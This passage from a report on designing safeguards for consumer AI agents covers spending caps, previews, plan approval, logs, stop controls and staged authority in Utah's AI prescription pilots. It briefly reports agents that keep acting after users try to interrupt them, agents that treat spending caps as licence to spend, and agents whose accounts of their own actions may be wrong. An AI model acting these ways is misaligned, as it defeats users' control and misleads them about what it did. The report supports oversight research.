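These figures don't contradict the FCA's 30%, because someone can prefer an agent that asks permission and still not want an agent at all. They also don't show that people would read the permission requests. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments with 841 people in which both control and better results affected whether people would delegate a decision. Their relative importance depended on the context, so a customer may insist on control over a message to a friend but give it up to get a cheaper phone contract.

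### Limits on what the agent may do

Some common design proposals draw on research about trust between people, and others on research about how people use machines or how machines behave. A few rest mostly on common sense.

| Main basis | Design choices |
|---|---|
| Research about people | Widening authority in stages |
| Research about machines | Setting autonomy by type of action, previews, plain logs, approving one plan, automated checks, a stop control, access to a human |
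| Both | Restraint in human-like presentation |
| Neither | Undo and delay, spending caps |

Setting autonomy by type of action means, for example, that an agent may search freely but must ask before it sends anything. This matches the preferences of the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study, who mainly wanted to approve emails before the agent sent them. Pochampally and colleagues suggest settings like a phone's app permissions, but warn that too many options may lead people to allow everything or nothing. If a customer never opens the settings, the provider's default determines what the agent may do without asking. Types of action are also crude categories, because "sending a message" covers both a thank-you note and a message that gives out a home address.

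A spending cap limits the loss from bad purchases even if nobody notices them. A cap on each purchase isn't enough, because an agent that may spend $40 at a time could still spend $400 in one night by making ten purchases. Adding a monthly cap of $100 would prevent that. The payment system should enforce both caps, since a language model can lose or misread an instruction. But a cap can't limit the harm from a message, and an agent may treat the cap as permission to spend, as in the example of Dana's lamp.

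### Checks before the agent acts

With a preview, the agent shows the customer the exact message or purchase and waits for approval. Previews matter most for actions that the customer can't reverse or that other people will see. In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, 15 of 20 students asked for better previews, more than asked for any other safeguard.

A preview gives customers a chance to refuse, but they may not see what is wrong. Pochampally and colleagues cite research by Virk and Liu in which people who weren't programmers often missed critical flaws in AI-generated analyses, even after a warning that AI makes mistakes. A preview should therefore show the consequence as well as the text. If a bicycle seller's agent wants to send "Tuesday at six is fine," the preview should add that the buyer already has the address and will come to the house. Previews also slow the agent down, and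 the agent can't preview a step that depends on the result of an earlier one.

For a long errand, the agent can ask the customer to approve one plan instead of many separate steps. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single requests, which suggests that they gave plans more thought. Plans may be especially useful to beginners, who often don't know what to specify. A participant in Shome and colleagues' study complained that the agent never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, and a plan could state that kind of assumption.

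Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which people misjudged how far to trust agents whose plans looked plausible but contained subtle errors. Approval of a plan should lapse when the plan changes. If a customer approved a $150 room that is no longer available, the agent needs new approval to book one at $190.

Automated checks don't depend on the customer's attention, and Anthropic's check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But they can't detect whether the customer wants a harmless action. Automated checks are therefore better suited to catching fraud and damage, while previews are better suited to decisions that depend on the customer's wishes.

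### Ways to notice and reverse a mistake

An agent can hold each email for a minute before sending it, or keep deleted messages for 30 days. These measures take little effort, and the Collective Intelligence Project reports that people want mistakes to be easy to undo. But a delay helps only if the customer is paying attention. If the agent writes an email at three in the morning and sends it ten minutes later unless somebody objects, it treats a sleeping customer's silence as consent. Delays are therefore safer when used alongside approval than in place of it.

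A plain log shows the customer what the agent changed, opened or sent. Several students in Pochampally and colleagues' study worried that the agent had read unrelated financial documents while looking for a tuition deadline, and a log would at least show whether it had. Participants in Shome and colleagues' study found existing logs hard to read because the important steps were buried in dense text. A summary such as "Read 14 emails, saved 1 file, sent nothing" would suit most people better, with the details available in one tap. The software should compile the log from recorded actions, because a language model's account of what it did may be wrong. Even an accurate log reveals a mistake only after the agent has made it.

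A stop control has to work when the agent isn't following instructions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways agents fail their users, includes agents that keep going after the user tries to interrupt them. Summer Yue could stop her agent only by running to her computer. Some of Shome and colleagues' participants asked for a pause or stop button.

One tap on a phone should cut off the agent's access to every account, without relying on the model to interpret a message telling it to stop. The phone should then show what the agent has already finished. Stopping halfway can cause problems, for instance if the agent has canceled the old car insurance but hasn't yet bought the new policy. A stop button doesn't help customers who haven't noticed a problem.

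Customers sometimes need help from a person. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 94% of those who used AI every day for work wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. The evidence is weaker when people have to choose between safeguards. Only 22% of the FCA's respondents put being able to opt out or speak to a human among the three things most likely to make them use AI for their finances, compared with 32% for clear rules protecting them and 30% for a proven record of accuracy. A human helper is expensive and may need to read private messages to understand the problem. The helper also needs the power to fix it, for example by cancelling an order or refunding a payment.

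### How human the agent should seem

A human-like manner can soften the loss of trust when an agent's work gets worse, as de Visser and colleagues found with advisers. This would be useful after a good agent makes an unlucky mistake, but it is dangerous when the agent has become unreliable.

A provider should keep its agent easy to talk to. Shome and colleagues describe participants who gradually came to treat the agent more like an administrative assistant, which helped them see how much they could delegate. The agent can use ordinary language without making claims that the product can't support. It shouldn't say that it cares, and it should promise to ask first only if the software makes it ask. After a mistake, "I can no longer delete your emails," if true, is more useful than "I feel terrible about this."

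### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Managers usually give new employees more authority as they prove themselves. A Utah pilot that Nolla Health announced on October 5, 2026 applies this idea to an AI system that prescribes acne treatment. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and within about 15 minutes the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages, based on the company's account.

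| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician | Not stated |

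To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve the move in writing. Patients can message a physician at any time at no extra cost.

These tests are useful, but they can't rule out rare problems. An AI that physicians agree with only 90% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of scoring 95 or better on 100 patients. And if none of 500 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 170. Acne treatment is a sensible place to start because serious harm should be much rarer than that.

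The third stage would catch common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, but by the time anyone reviews it, the patients may already be using the medicine.

An earlier pilot in Utah drew objections even though it was staged. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and in April it recommended suspending the program immediately. The board argued that every renewal needs a clinical decision, because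 patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A staged rollout therefore needs independent experts from the beginning to help decide whether the task is suitable for AI at all.

Consumer agents lack most of the features that make the acne pilot reassuring. The pilot's reviewers are physicians, but an agent's reviewer is usually the customer, who may approve requests without reading them. If a provider counted those approvals as agreement, its agent could pass a 95% agreement test without anyone checking what it did. In a fairer test, trained reviewers would check the agent's work on a large set of realistic errands, and the provider would repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

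Nolla also can't widen the AI's authority without the state's approval. The company's agreement with the state (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. It forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. A company that sells a shopping agent usually needs only the customer's permission to widen the agent's authority.

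### Defaults for someone who never opens the settings

Suppose Marta runs a flower stall and uses an agent for email and shopping. She will never open the settings, so the defaults must be safe if she changes nothing, and any later choice has to come up in conversation. The defaults below might be reasonable.

| Action | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The agent acts alone, but opens only the messages it needs | A search changes nothing, though it can expose private information |
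| Drafting | The agent acts alone and leaves the draft unsent | Marta can ignore a bad draft |
| Saving a file | The agent acts alone in its own folder, tells her, and never overwrites anything | She can easily delete a file, but a silent change may surprise her |
| Sending | The agent shows her the recipient, the text and any consequence, waits for approval, then holds the message for a minute | Other people will see the message, and she can't take it back |
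| Buying for $40 or less | The agent asks the first time and may offer to repeat the same order without asking, up to $100 a month | The possible loss is small, and she has already chosen the item |
| Buying for more than $40 | The agent always asks, and shows the seller, full price and return terms | One mistake could cost more than many questions |

Horvitz's rule shows why repeat orders differ from new ones. Suppose answering a question takes 25 cents' worth of Marta's time, and returning an unwanted $40 order costs her $10 in postage and trouble. The agent should buy without asking only if it is more than 97.5% sure that she wants the item. It could reach that level of certainty for the ribbon she agreed to reorder every month, but is unlikely to for a new kind of vase. If an unwanted $400 order would cost her $100 to fix, the agent would have to be more than 99.75% sure.

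The $40 limit is a judgment, and a lower limit would suit people with little money to spare. The agent should also ask about anything Marta can't return, whatever the price. A restaurant booking, for example, may be free to make but expensive to cancel.

The strict rule for sending will sometimes annoy Marta. If she sends ten emails a day through the agent and spends 15 seconds on each preview, checking takes two and a half minutes a day. That seems reasonable at first, and Oh and colleagues' participants minded unnecessary questions less than unapproved actions. After Marta has approved 20 similar replies without changing them, the agent could ask, "Should I answer questions about opening hours without showing you?" If she says yes, the permission should cover only that kind of reply, and never a message that gives out her address, arranges a visit or agrees to a price. If she doesn't answer,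 the agent should keep asking before it sends.

These defaults might have prevented the unexpected visit to Matt Robb's home. He would have seen a preview showing that a buyer was about to get his address and come over, but it would have helped only if he read it.

### The provider's interest in more use

Such defaults would probably make people use an agent less, at least at first. Providers usually want more use, because it can bring in subscriptions, commissions or advertising. DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* reports that Karen Croxson of the UK's competition authority stressed at an event that consumers will benefit from agents only if they trust the agents to act in their interests. But a provider can also profit from customers who trust its agent more than they should.

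The FCA's survey compared two groups of people who use AI at least monthly: those who trusted it to admit when it doesn't know something or to avoid misleading them, and those who didn't. In the trusting group, 51% said they would probably or definitely use an AI that acts alone, compared with 21% of the others. They were also more likely to mistakenly believe that they could complain if AI advice went wrong (39%, compared with 18%). A provider that corrected these beliefs might lose some of the customers most willing to use its agent.

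High usage can hide an AI agent's mistakes. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle of Doctronic described repeat use as "off the charts." Repeat use is good evidence that patients find the service convenient, but not that the renewals were right.

The provider's and the customer's interests overlap when mistakes are obvious. Blackbox asked people what they would do after a costly mistake, such as an agent booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Fourteen percent said they would stop using the agent, and 55% said they would not let it handle financial tasks. But 31% said they would carry on as before and treat the mistake as their own, as some of Shome and colleagues' participants did. The provider loses little when those customers find a mistake, and nothing when customers never notice one.

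*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) uses Amazon's shopping agent to illustrate this conflict. The agent can recommend and buy products, including some from other shops, but users aren't told how it weighs Amazon's own products and advertisers against the alternatives. Disclosure alone would not solve this, because customers can't see the options the agent rejected. The paper proposes a legal duty of loyalty for companies that build and run agents, requiring them to act in the user's best interests within the task and avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest.

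A duty of loyalty would help most when an agent steers a customer toward a worse hotel for a commission. It is harder to apply to a provider that merely asks too few questions. The provider can reply that customers dislike prompts and often don't read them, and Anthropic's results would support that claim. Courts would then have to decide whether the prompt the provider removed was useful.

Better measurements would help settle that. A provider could plant harmless test mistakes, with customers' consent, and publish how many of them people catch with the help of its previews. It could also publish how often its agent oversteps when sending, buying and deleting. These figures would be more informative than surveys of whether customers feel in control. According to the law firm Wiggin, UK regulators have suggested releasing agents' capabilities in stages so that they can be monitored in real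 time. If a regulator also had to approve each increase in authority, as in Utah, the company that profits from wider use would no longer decide alone when customers are ready for it.
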